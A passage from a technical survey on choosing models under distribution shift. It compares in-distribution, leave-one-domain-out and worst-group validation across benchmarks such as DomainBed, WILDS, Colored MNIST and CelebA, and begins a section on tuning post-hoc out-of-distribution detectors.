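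Their argument starts from a bound. Suppose nature draws domains at random from some population of domains, and we have n training domains with m examples each. Let L be a model's expected error on a new domain and L̂ its average error on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model in the class satisfies

L ≤ L̂ + 2R_mn + 2R_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

The two R terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the class of models can fit random noise. An ordinary bound for a single distribution has only one such term, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Here the second, R_n, shrinks only as the number of domains grows. A flexible model can overfit the training hospitals as well as the training scans. Li and colleagues conclude that the best model for new domains is simpler than the best model for known ones, and that validation on examples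 from known domains will favour models that are too complex.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at the scale of these benchmarks. With three training domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 2.35, which is already above the maximum possible error of 1. Getting that term below 0.1 would take about 1,700 domains. The theorem gives a reason to expect simpler models to do better, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

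Li and colleagues used linear classifiers on fixed features from a pretrained network. Such a classifier has one important hyperparameter, the strength of the penalty on large weights. Training it involves no random initial weights, so they could search a wide range of strengths thoroughly. They chose the strength using either held-out examples from the training domains or whole held-out domains.

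Whole-domain validation gave higher accuracy in 8 of 11 comparisons and was worse by 0.1 or 0.2 points in the other three. The average gain was 1.9 points. Whole-domain validation also chose a stronger penalty on average in all 11 comparisons. The largest gain was on Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. A plausible reason is that a weakly penalised classifier can learn the background at each camera location, which helps with more pictures from those locations but not with pictures from a new location.

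Koh and colleagues also found some benefit from validating on shifted data. They tuned ERM on six WILDS datasets, once with held-out ID examples and once with a separate shifted validation set. The shifted set gave better OOD results on three datasets and the same results on the other three. The F1 score rose from 29.8 to 31.0 on wildlife photographs, accuracy in the worst region rose from 31.9% to 32.8% on satellite images, and accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.3% on tissue slides.

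These gains are uncertain. Accuracy on the tissue slides varied so much between training runs that the 4.5-point gain is only about 1.8 standard errors. The gain also came with a drop in ID accuracy from 98.7% to 93.2%. And a good score at one new hospital didn't ensure a good score at another. Models with the chosen settings averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital, and their accuracy varied much more at the test hospital.

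The three studies gave whole-domain validation quite different tasks:

| Study | Source of the validation domain | Candidates | Change in OOD result compared with ID validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | A training domain, removed while the scored model trains | 20 random settings of a deep network | −0.8 points for ERM, without Colored MNIST |
| Li and colleagues | A training domain, removed while the scored model trains | Many penalty strengths for a linear classifier | +1.9 points on average |
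| Koh and colleagues | An additional domain that never serves for training | Small grids of settings for a deep network, and every epoch | 0 to +4.5 points, depending on the dataset |

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues trained the tissue-slide models on data from three hospitals under both selection rules, but selection on the shifted validation set also used labelled slides from a fourth hospital. The comparison shows that such slides can help with tuning, but not whether they would have helped more as training data.

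Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out one of the training domains, so each model it scores has trained on one fewer domain. On PACS, which has three training domains, the setting that works best for training on two domains is then used to train on three. On Colored MNIST, which has three domains including the test domain, each scored model has trained on just one. Training-domain validation doesn't have this problem, because it scores models trained on all the available domains.

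Li and colleagues have another explanation for DomainBed's result. They think 20 random settings and three repetitions are too few to tune a deep network reliably, so noise hid the advantage of whole-domain validation. If they are right, the advantage should appear for neural networks too once there are more candidates and less noise.

### A domain-aware rule on fresh benchmarks

Zaveri's November 2026 study has more candidates and averages validation scores over several training seeds. The eight tasks described earlier, with 64 settings each, come from VLCS and Office-Home, two of DomainBed's datasets. On these tasks, leave-one-domain-out validation had an average regret of 2.063 points, more than twice the 0.943 points for training-domain validation.

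This is evidence against noise alone explaining DomainBed's result, but it isn't conclusive. VLCS and Office-Home are also the two datasets on which Li and colleagues found almost no benefit, with differences between −0.2 and +0.5 points.

On Office-Home, leave-one-domain-out scores had a rank correlation of 0.980 with target accuracy, compared with 0.941 for pooled validation accuracy. On VLCS, leave-one-domain-out scores had the lower correlation, 0.668 compared with 0.806. A high correlation across all 64 settings doesn't guarantee a good choice among the best few.

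Zaveri used these results to design a rule that combines both kinds of validation. It first keeps the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy, then scores each by the mean of its leave-one-domain-out accuracies minus their standard deviation. Suppose one setting's accuracies on three left-out domains are 80%, 70% and 60%, and another's are 70%, 68% and 66%. The first has a higher mean (70 against 68) but also a higher standard deviation (8.2 against 1.6). The final scores are 61.8 and 66.4, so the rule picks the second setting.

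Zaveri then held the rule fixed and tested it on two benchmarks that were not used to design it. These were Terra Incognita, which has four test domains, and SVIRO, which has pictures of the interiors of ten car models. Accuracy here is averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Benchmark | Gain over training-domain validation | Domains won | Domains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
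| Terra Incognita | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined gain runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points. Weighting the 14 domains equally, instead of the benchmarks, turns the average gain into a loss of about 0.05 points. Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model.

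As intended, the rule chose a setting with a better mean-minus-deviation score on the training domains than the one pooled validation chose in all 14 tasks. Only five of its choices did better on the target. In 11 tasks, which of the two settings did better depended on the random seed of the final training run, so much of the difference between them was noise.

An earlier experiment in the same study tried a simpler score that gave equal weight to the average and the worst leave-one-domain-out accuracy. With the main search method, this score lowered target accuracy by 0.121 points on PACS, well within the noise, and by 0.344 points on product reviews, where the interval excluded zero. It also required three training runs per candidate, compared with one for pooled validation.

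These results make a large average benefit from Zaveri's fixed rule unlikely on these two benchmarks. The two rules may still differ, since the interval allows a gain or a loss of more than half a point. The results also cover only one pretrained network and a short training run of 200 updates. With longer training, a network could overfit its training domains more, and a rule that penalises overfitting might then help more. Zaveri didn't train all 64 settings to completion on the two new benchmarks, so the regret of both rules there is unknown.

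### Settings, model families and checkpoints

In *Medical Image Segmentation*, also from November 2026, five of six searches were misses. That count overstates how bad the misses were, because a search with several test sets counts as a miss if a different setting wins on any one of them.

Selecting by in-distribution validation lost little on skin images, as on polyps. In the skin-image search, the chosen learning rate had an average overlap score 0.002 below the best. Two runs with identical settings can differ by 0.013, so these searches provide no evidence of a measurable loss from validation.

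A change can also raise the validation score while making little difference under shift. In breast ultrasound, the researchers varied how much of a pretrained network they allowed to change. Going from the smallest to the largest of four settings raised the validation score by 0.046 but changed the score on each shifted set by less than 0.005. Choosing by validation did no harm here because the alternatives performed about equally well on the shifted data.

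The same study contains a case where the cost would have been much larger. All six searches compared settings within one type of model. The researchers also compared types of model, and on breast ultrasound the results were:

| Model | Validation score | Average score on two shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net, trained from scratch | 0.824 | 0.622 |
| Plain U-Net, trained from scratch | 0.818 | 0.643 |
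| Adapted pretrained network | 0.803 | 0.709 |

Choosing among these three by validation score would select the residual U-Net, which is the worst on the shifted sets. The regret is 0.087, several times the run-to-run difference. The validation set had only 54 images and each figure comes from a single run, so the order of the validation scores is uncertain. But the pretrained network also beat both U-Nets on all six shifted sets of polyp and skin images, while the in-domain scores on polyps were almost tied. This fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that pretrained models can follow a different line from models trained from scratch. Low regret in a search over learning rates is therefore weak evidence that validation can choose between a pretrained network and one trained from scratch.

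Even within one type of model, two settings can tie on ID data and differ under shift, so ID validation can't choose between them. In a small test with 326 polyp images, stronger weight decay left the ID score at 0.795 but raised the average on the shifted sets from 0.585 to 0.602, a gain slightly larger than the run-to-run difference.

A much larger gap appears in Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They study new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, a network that has learned from yellow apples and green bananas should recognise a green apple. They trained more than 3,600 models on pictures that excluded certain combinations, then tested the models on those combinations.

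For each training run, one study compared the checkpoint that had the best ID validation accuracy to the one that had the best test accuracy. Their test accuracies differed by 9.26 points on average. Validating on a combination held out from the training data, a small-scale version of whole-domain validation, gave a slightly larger gap of 9.97 points. A weighted mixture of the two validation scores did no better than ID validation.

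The 9.26 points are not comparable with DomainBed's oracle gap of about two points. Camposampiero and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same run, so their figure covers the choice of when to stop training but not the choice of hyperparameters. Their oracle was also much stronger because it took the highest test accuracy at any moment in training, while DomainBed's oracle selected from only 20 final checkpoints using separate held-out examples.

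The maximum over many checkpoints is high partly because accuracy fluctuates. Suppose a run has 50 checkpoints whose test accuracies vary independently around 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best checkpoint will score about 77% on average. Picking a checkpoint at random therefore has an average regret of about 7 points, and no rule without test labels can do better if the fluctuations are unrelated to everything else it can measure. Some of the 9.26 points may come from such fluctuations, but we can't tell how much from the average alone.

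The rest could come from checkpoints that tie at the maximum validation score, as the fake-news classifiers nearly did. In the same paper's main experiments, almost every model reached perfect accuracy on familiar combinations. Validating on a held-out combination would avoid such ties, but accuracy on one combination may be a poor guide to accuracy on the others.

### Leakage through the search range

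Knowledge of test results can influence a comparison through the search range as well as through the design of a selection rule. Choosing which learning rates and penalties to try before a search starts is also a form of selection, and anyone who has already seen results on the test distribution can use them to make that choice.

In the invented example with candidates A, B and C, ID validation picked A and had a regret of 7 points. Suppose the researcher had noticed in an earlier experiment that settings like A's do badly in snow, and had excluded them from the search. ID validation would then pick B, and its regret would appear to be zero. A practitioner with a new kind of shift wouldn't know which settings to exclude, so the regret would be 7 points again.

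A narrower range also makes random search more likely to find good settings. If good settings make up 5% of the range, 20 random draws include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Cutting the range to a tenth of its width around those settings raises their share to half, and 20 draws are then almost certain to include one. A researcher who has spent months developing a new method may know where to narrow its range but use a generic range for the baseline. The new method then looks better against the baseline than it would for a user who had to tune both.

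Fixed settings can leak in the same way. Rotated MNIST is a DomainBed dataset whose domains differ only in how far the digits are turned. A researcher who knew this could add randomly rotated digits to the training data and do very well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out such changes to the training data for their synthetic datasets, because the researcher knows in advance which features will carry over. They allow general-purpose changes, such as random crops and colour shifts, on natural-image datasets, where a practitioner could reasonably make them too.

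One safeguard is to take the search ranges from other data. For the penalty weights of two methods in WILDS, Koh and colleagues started from DomainBed's defaults and tried three or four values. For methods other than ERM, they reused most other settings from their ERM search. This prevents researchers from giving a favoured method a specially chosen range, but it may put those methods at a disadvantage, since the best learning rate for ERM may not suit them.

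Zaveri used the same ranges for PACS and all four later image benchmarks, so results on Terra Incognita and SVIRO couldn't have influenced the ranges for those two datasets. Both rules chose from the same 64 settings, so a favourable range couldn't give only one of them better candidates. It could still hide a difference between the rules, since two rules will perform almost equally well if the range contains hardly any bad settings. But a rule could still choose badly on VLCS and Office-Home, where the best setting beat the median one by at least 2.8 points in every task.

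## What does in-distribution validation reward, and when does it pick a failing model?

In the benchmark searches described so far, choosing by ID accuracy usually lowered OOD accuracy by a point or two, but in some documented cases the drop was 20 points or more. ID validation rewards whatever helps a model predict labels in the training distribution, including features that no longer predict them after a shift. It also can't separate candidates that have the same ID accuracy but behave differently on shifted data.

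### A feature that reverses

The clearest example is Colored MNIST, the dataset that had such a large effect on DomainBed's averages. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and those from 5 to 9 as 1, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Finally, they coloured each image red or green according to its label, but gave the other colour to 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

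A classifier can follow the shape of the digit or its colour, with these expected accuracies:

| Classifier follows | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training average | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

A model that follows colour scores 10 points higher on ID validation than one that follows shape. When shape and colour point to different labels in the training domains, colour is more likely to be right, so even with both features available, the most accurate ID classifier always follows colour and scores only 10% on the test domain.

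The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained behaved roughly like this. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains, where it could exceed 85% by memorising some of the images, and 17.1% on the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network given only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

The two training domains contain a clue, because colour is less reliable in one than in the other. Pooling the validation examples discards that clue, but some rules that keep the domains separate would also choose colour. Colour's accuracy in its worse training domain is 80%, above shape's 75%. Zaveri's score, the mean accuracy minus the standard deviation, would be 85 − 5 = 80 for colour and 75 for shape. A rule of this form would prefer shape only if it subtracted more than twice the standard deviation, and nothing in the training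 data indicates that the multiplier should be above two.

The result also depends on how noisy the labels are. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a simplified version with two bits of input, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. In one setting, 10% of labels are reversed, and colour fails to match the label in 20% of images in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is then right 90% of the time and colour 77.5%, so ID validation would choose shape by 12.5 points. In this version, ID validation fails only when the misleading feature predicts the training labels better than the reliable one.

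### How validation weakens a method's penalty

With training-domain validation, all nine of DomainBed's methods averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% over the three possible test domains of Colored MNIST, so they looked equally good. Oracle selection separated them, with IRM at 70.2% and ERM at 58.5%. The results for each test domain show where the difference comes from:

| Method and selection rule | Colour matches 90% of test labels | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% | Average |
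|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM, oracle | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

In the first two columns, the domain with reversed colours was one of the training domains. Colour therefore predicted the label correctly on only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so relying on it didn't help, and every method learned shape. In the third column, colour predicted the label well in both training domains. IRM's search produced models that scored about 65% on the reversed domain, but training-domain validation selected models that scored 10%, a regret of about 55 points.

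Leave-one-domain-out validation did even worse on this dataset, averaging 34.2% for ERM, and the same arithmetic may explain why. Suppose the training domains are the one where colour matches 80% of labels and the one where it matches 10%. A model trained on only one of them learns to use colour and scores 10% or 20% on the other. A model that has learned nothing scores about 50% on both. The rule therefore rewards settings that prevent learning. In the two cases where the reversed domain was available for training, ERM's accuracy under this rule was 46.0% and 46.6%, slightly below chance.

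IRM's own formula shows how training-domain validation defeats it. As Arjovsky and colleagues define the practical version, training minimises this sum over the training domains:

Σ_e [R_e + λ(∂R_e/∂w)²]

R_e is the average loss in domain e. The loss measures error and is larger when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The number w multiplies the classifier's output and stays fixed at 1. Raising w slightly would make every prediction more confident, so the derivative measures whether the model is too confident or not confident enough in that domain. The penalty is zero if the model's confidence is right in every training domain. The hyperparameter λ sets the penalty's weight.

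A model that follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the domain where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time. A model that follows shape with 75% confidence has the right confidence in both. With the standard logarithmic loss, the two compare as follows:

| Model | Total loss | Total penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Follows colour, 85% confident | 0.845 | 0.015 |
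| Follows shape, 75% confident | 1.125 | 0 |

Shape has the lower sum only if 0.015λ exceeds the 0.280 difference in loss, so λ must be above about 19. DomainBed drew λ uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000, so about 38% of draws fall below 19. Twenty draws almost certainly include at least one below 19. A candidate with such a λ learns colour, gets the best ID accuracy and is selected. A real network can also mix the two features, so its exact threshold will differ.

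ID validation thus favors penalty weights too small to have an effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't report which weights the rule selected, but IRM's score of 10.1% on the reversed domain is what a penalty too weak to matter would produce. The same thing can happen to any method that works by removing a feature. If removing the feature lowers ID accuracy, the rule selects the setting that removes least. Once validation has selected weak penalties, the methods all behave like ordinary training, and comparing them doesn't show whether any of them would have worked.

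### Candidates that tie

In Colored MNIST the failing model has the higher ID score. In other tasks the failing and the successful model have the same score.

Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, trained neural networks to imitate classical algorithms, such as sorting a list or searching a network of connected points. The training and validation problems had 16 points and the test problems had 64. Many networks learned the small problems almost perfectly and then differed widely on the large ones:

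| Task | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest order in which to multiply a chain of matrices | 99.5% for every model | About 60% for some, about 80% for others |
| Find the points whose removal splits a network | 100% for every architecture | 69% to 88% |
| Find the links whose removal splits a network | Almost 100% from an early stage of training | Rises from about 30% to above 90% during the rest of training |

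On the third task, the result depends on how the selection code breaks ties between checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy. Keeping the first may select a checkpoint with an OOD accuracy near 30%, while keeping the last would select one above 90%. But keeping the last is not a safe general rule, because longer training lowered OOD accuracy for most of the tissue-slide networks discussed earlier.

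Breaking the ties with a finer measure than accuracy, such as the loss, would still rank the candidates by how well they do on small problems. When Mahdavi and colleagues blended the parameters of two of their matrix-chain models in varying proportions, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions over part of the range.

Ties like these arise because different procedures can give the same answers on the training distribution. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network level by level, and depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before turning back. If the network is a tree, with no loops, the two produce the same output. A model trained only on trees could learn either one, and validating on more trees would not show which one it had learned.

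The general name for this problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can still differ in ways that matter outside that domain. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Mean accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

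If the pixelated scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 models should be about 5.4 points above the mean. As with the fluctuating checkpoints described earlier, ID validation is unlikely to find it. All 50 models used the same hyperparameters, so a practitioner who tunes with one run per setting will see this variation in addition to any caused by the settings.

A shifted validation set can separate tied models, but only by how well they handle that particular shift. One of Mahdavi and colleagues' neural networks scored above 98% at finding critical links, those whose removal would split a cluster from the rest, in the larger test graphs. Most of those links were in simple chains that stuck out from the rest of the graph. The researchers then built 1,000 pairs of new graphs. In one graph of each pair, a single critical link joined two large clusters. In the other, a second link also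 joined the clusters, so neither link was critical. The neural network handled both graphs correctly in seven pairs, while random guessing would have done so in about 250.

### Giving up ID accuracy

Colored MNIST is an extreme case because the colours reverse. A misleading feature only has to become less reliable for the model with the highest ID accuracy to be the wrong choice. Teney and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. A simple version of their setting has one stable feature, x₁, and one unstable feature, x₂:

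y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + α × (separate noise)

Both noise terms have a variance of 1. The relation between x₁ and y never changes, but α is different in the ID and OOD data. Suppose α = 1 in the ID data. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁, with an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features is their average, ½x₁ + ½x₂, with a squared error of ¼ + ¼α². These are the errors before and after two possible shifts:

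| Model | ID (α = 1) | Small shift (α = 1.5) | Large shift (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.50 | 0.81 | 2.50 |

ID validation chooses the model with both features. This is the right choice after the small shift, even though x₂ has become less reliable, but it becomes the wrong one once α exceeds √3, or about 1.73. Under the theorem, also, adding an unstable feature always lowers the ID error, and it raises the OOD error if the feature changes enough.

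Teney and colleagues call this situation misspecification: searching for high ID accuracy works against OOD accuracy, whereas in an underspecified task it leaves OOD accuracy undetermined. Breaking ties with information about the shift can help with underspecification, but misspecification requires accepting a candidate with a visibly lower validation score.

Teney and colleagues draw their main evidence from the tissue slides. The retrained networks described earlier covered only a narrow range of ID accuracies, so the researchers widened it by training 24 last layers at a time on the same fixed features, with a penalty whenever two layers responded to the same features in the same way. This forced some of the classifiers to use features that ordinary training neglects. In the resulting plots, OOD accuracy at first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best OOD models were not the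 best ID models.

They also tested five other datasets, which they picked from the literature without knowing what pattern to expect, and found some degree of reversal on four:

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Assign papers from a later period to 172 subject categories | Clear trade-off, between methods and between checkpoints |
| Waterbirds | Tell land birds from water birds when the usual backgrounds are swapped | Clear trade-off, between methods and between checkpoints |
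| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments about different groups of people | Noticeable trade-off when training the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits | Classify portraits from a later period as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Hospital records | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Mostly positive |

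These results vary in strength. The abstracts are the best real example, because the shift is the passage of time and the trade-off is clear. The waterbird images are artificial: they were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and the relation between bird and background was deliberately reversed for testing. On the hospital records, ID validation would have found most of the available improvement, which came from balancing the two classes during training.

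A trade-off among one set of candidates also doesn't prove that the task requires one. Teney and colleagues point out that the best published methods for the tissue slides use extra knowledge about the task and beat all the models in their study on both ID and OOD accuracy. A practitioner who sees a trade-off may gain more by adding better candidates than by choosing differently among the existing ones.

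### Did earlier studies miss these cases?

Earlier large comparisons had mostly found that ID and OOD accuracy rise together. In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many pretrained networks on many datasets and saw several patterns, but no case where more accurate models were less robust. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies could easily miss these cases because of how they chose their models.

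Suppose two training runs each produce three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Run 1: ID / OOD | Run 2: ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 96% / 80% | 96% / 84% |
| Middle | 97% / 74% | 97% / 79% |
| Late | 98% / 68% | 98% / 74% |

Within each run, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. A study that keeps only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy from each run will plot just two points, both at 98% ID accuracy, with OOD accuracies of 68% and 74%. These points lie on a vertical line, so a reader would conclude that OOD accuracy varies for reasons unrelated to ID accuracy. Training every model for the same large number of passes has a similar effect, as in the pooled tissue-slide plot described earlier. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical line for those data.

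Two published studies also chose models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which limited what they could learn about out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Lynch and colleagues (2023) created a benchmark, tuned every method for ID accuracy, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods had ID accuracies of 98% to 99%, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Angarano and colleagues (2022) compared types of network using training-domain validation. Their study could not have found a network that did better on new domains but had lower ID accuracy, because the selection rule would have discarded it.

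This argument shows that the earlier evidence was weaker than it looked. It doesn't show that reversals are common, because a study that can't detect a pattern can't show how often it occurs. The argument also applies less to the CIFAR-10 experiments of Miller and colleagues, who deliberately varied training length and regularisation and still found that models fell close to one line.

### How common are reversals?

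Other evidence suggests that reversals seldom matter much in ordinary hyperparameter searches. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared ID selection with oracle selection on two large image collections. DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, and NICO++ contains photographs in different surroundings, such as grass or water. They held out three domains at a time for testing:

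| Test domains | ID selection | Oracle, separate choice for each domain | Oracle, one choice for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 39.94% | 40.76% | 40.47% |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 41.64% | 41.71% | 41.68% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28% | 75.54% | 75.01% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 76.71% | 77.20% | 76.81% |

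Yu and colleagues made this comparison to measure how much an oracle inflates published results, but it also puts an upper limit on the OOD accuracy lost by selecting on ID accuracy. Even with test labels and a separate choice for each domain, selection could gain only 0.07 to 1.26 points. When one model had to be chosen for all three test domains, as is usual in deployment, the gain was at most 0.72 points. These gains would have been larger if the candidate with the highest ID accuracy had often done much worse OOD than another candidate.

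A small gap may also mean that the search contained few better models, since the oracle can choose only among the candidates it is given. If every candidate in a Colored MNIST search relied on colour, ID validation would have zero regret even though every model would have only 10% OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues say that researchers lack reliable ways to find models with high OOD accuracy, so an ordinary search may contain few models that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. Low regret is good evidence that a practitioner with similar candidates needn't worry about the selection rule, but much weaker evidence that no better model exists.

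Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur. Their figure of four cases out of five comes from datasets that researchers use because models fail on them, so it doesn't generalize to deployments. DomainNet and NICO++ may understate the frequency, since their domains differ mainly in style or surroundings and the object labels stay the same.

The source of the labels gives some indication of how plausible a reversal is. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues discuss tasks in which people label images by looking at them. The relation between image and label is then likely to stay the same, because annotators in different places judge images in much the same way. The relation is less secure when the label comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray. A reversal is therefore more plausible in tasks like the X-ray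 one, but it is still possible when people label the images by eye, because a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass.

The size of the expected shift also matters, as the linear example shows. Teney and colleagues suggest a rough order, which they describe as informal. With very mild shifts, such as collecting the same kind of photographs again, ID and OOD accuracy rise together. As more features become unreliable, the relation weakens and may reverse. With the most extreme shifts, every model does badly, so selection hardly matters. A practitioner without OOD labels can't tell directly where a task falls in this order.

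### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

ID validation usually means choosing the model with the highest average accuracy, but labelled ID data can support other criteria, such as worst-group accuracy. The practitioner divides the validation examples into groups, where each group is normally a combination of a class and some other attribute, such as "blond" and "male". They then measure accuracy in each group and choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group.

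CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shows why the two criteria can disagree. The task is to recognise blond hair. Of the 162,770 training photographs, only 1,387, or 0.85%, show blond men. A model that gets all of these wrong loses less than one point of average accuracy. Take two invented candidates:

| Candidate | Blond men | Everyone else | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
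| A | 0% | 96% | 95.2% | 0% |
| B | 85% | 94% | 93.9% | 85% |

Average accuracy picks A. If blond men made up a quarter of the people in deployment, A would score 72% and B about 92%.

Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy after any shift that changes only how common each group is and leaves the examples within each group the same. This is because accuracy after such a shift is a weighted average of the group accuracies. Choosing the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy therefore gives the best guarantee that holds for every mix of the groups.

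This criterion would choose correctly on Colored MNIST without any test data. The groups are the four combinations of label and colour. A model that follows colour gets every image wrong in the two groups where the colour doesn't match the label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that follows shape gets about 75% in each group. The ID validation set therefore contains enough information to reject the colour model, but averaging accuracy across the groups hides it.

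Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much the criterion matters in practice. They compared seven training methods on four datasets: CelebA, waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. For each method and dataset they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, with five runs of each. They then chose the combination and the stopping point either by worst-group accuracy or by average accuracy on the validation set. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on test data for four of the methods, averaged over the datasets:

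| Training method | Group labels in training? | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Just Train Twice trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. Group subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size, and group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

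Selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points across the seven methods. The worst method with worst-group selection reached 69.6%, while the best method with average selection reached 68.4%. ERM, which trains without group labels, beat group DRO by almost 8 points when ERM was selected with group labels and group DRO without them. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

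This is useful because a validation set is usually much smaller than a training set and so cheaper to annotate. It also changes how to read claims about methods that need no group labels. Just Train Twice trains without group labels. It slightly outperforms ERM when both are tuned with group labels, but falls 3.5 points behind when both are tuned without them. It has two more hyperparameters than ERM, and practitioners have no good way to set them without group labels.

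Worst-group selection depends on listing the right groups. Dividing the digits by label and colour protects against a change in colours, but gives no such guarantee if people start writing with thicker pens. The attribute must also vary within classes in the ID data. If every image of one class were red and every image of the other green, the groups that expose the problem would be empty.

Small groups also make the estimates noisy. A random validation set of 10,000 CelebA photographs would contain about 85 blond men. If a model classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is 4.3 percentage points, so the best score among 50 settings and many checkpoints will be partly due to luck. Collecting more validation examples from the rare groups reduces this noise, and those examples can still come from the original distribution.

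## How are detectors tuned without examples of new classes?

The classifiers compared so far usually differ in at least some measure of ID performance. Many detectors, however, work on top of a trained classifier without changing its predictions. Every setting of such a detector has the same ID accuracy, so tuning has to rely on something else.

### Detectors added after training

A trained network turns a picture into a list of numbers called activations, and then into one number per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A detector added after training uses these numbers to calculate how unusual the picture looks.

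The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, combines all the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i, and T is a constant called the temperature. Higher energy means a more unusual input. Suppose a network with three classes gives one picture logits of 12, 5 and 5, and another logits of 7, 0 and 0. The highest class probability is 99.8% for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With T = 1, the energies are −12.0 and −7.0, so the second picture looks more unusual. On CIFAR-10, using energy instead of the highest class probability lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images from 51.04% to 33.01%. Higher temperatures made detection worse, so Liu and colleagues fix T at 1, which leaves nothing to tune.

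Most other detectors have at least one parameter. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed in *ReAct* that unknown inputs often produce a few very large activations, which make the network overconfident. They therefore replace every activation above a cap c with c before calculating the logits and the energy. If c is 1, the activations 0.4, 0.9 and 5.0 become 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. A cap that is too high leaves the large activations in place, while one that is too low erases information the detector needs. They set the cap at a percentile of the activations on ID data.

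A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scores a picture by the distance between its activations and those of the k-th closest training image, so k is the parameter. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, searched values of k from 1 to 500. They also tuned three detectors that reshape the activations. ASH keeps only the largest activations, and its parameter is the share to remove. VRA sets low activations to zero, raises the middle ones and caps the high ones, which takes three parameters. PLF uses a more flexible function made of straight segments, with seven parameters.

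### Why ID data can't rank the settings

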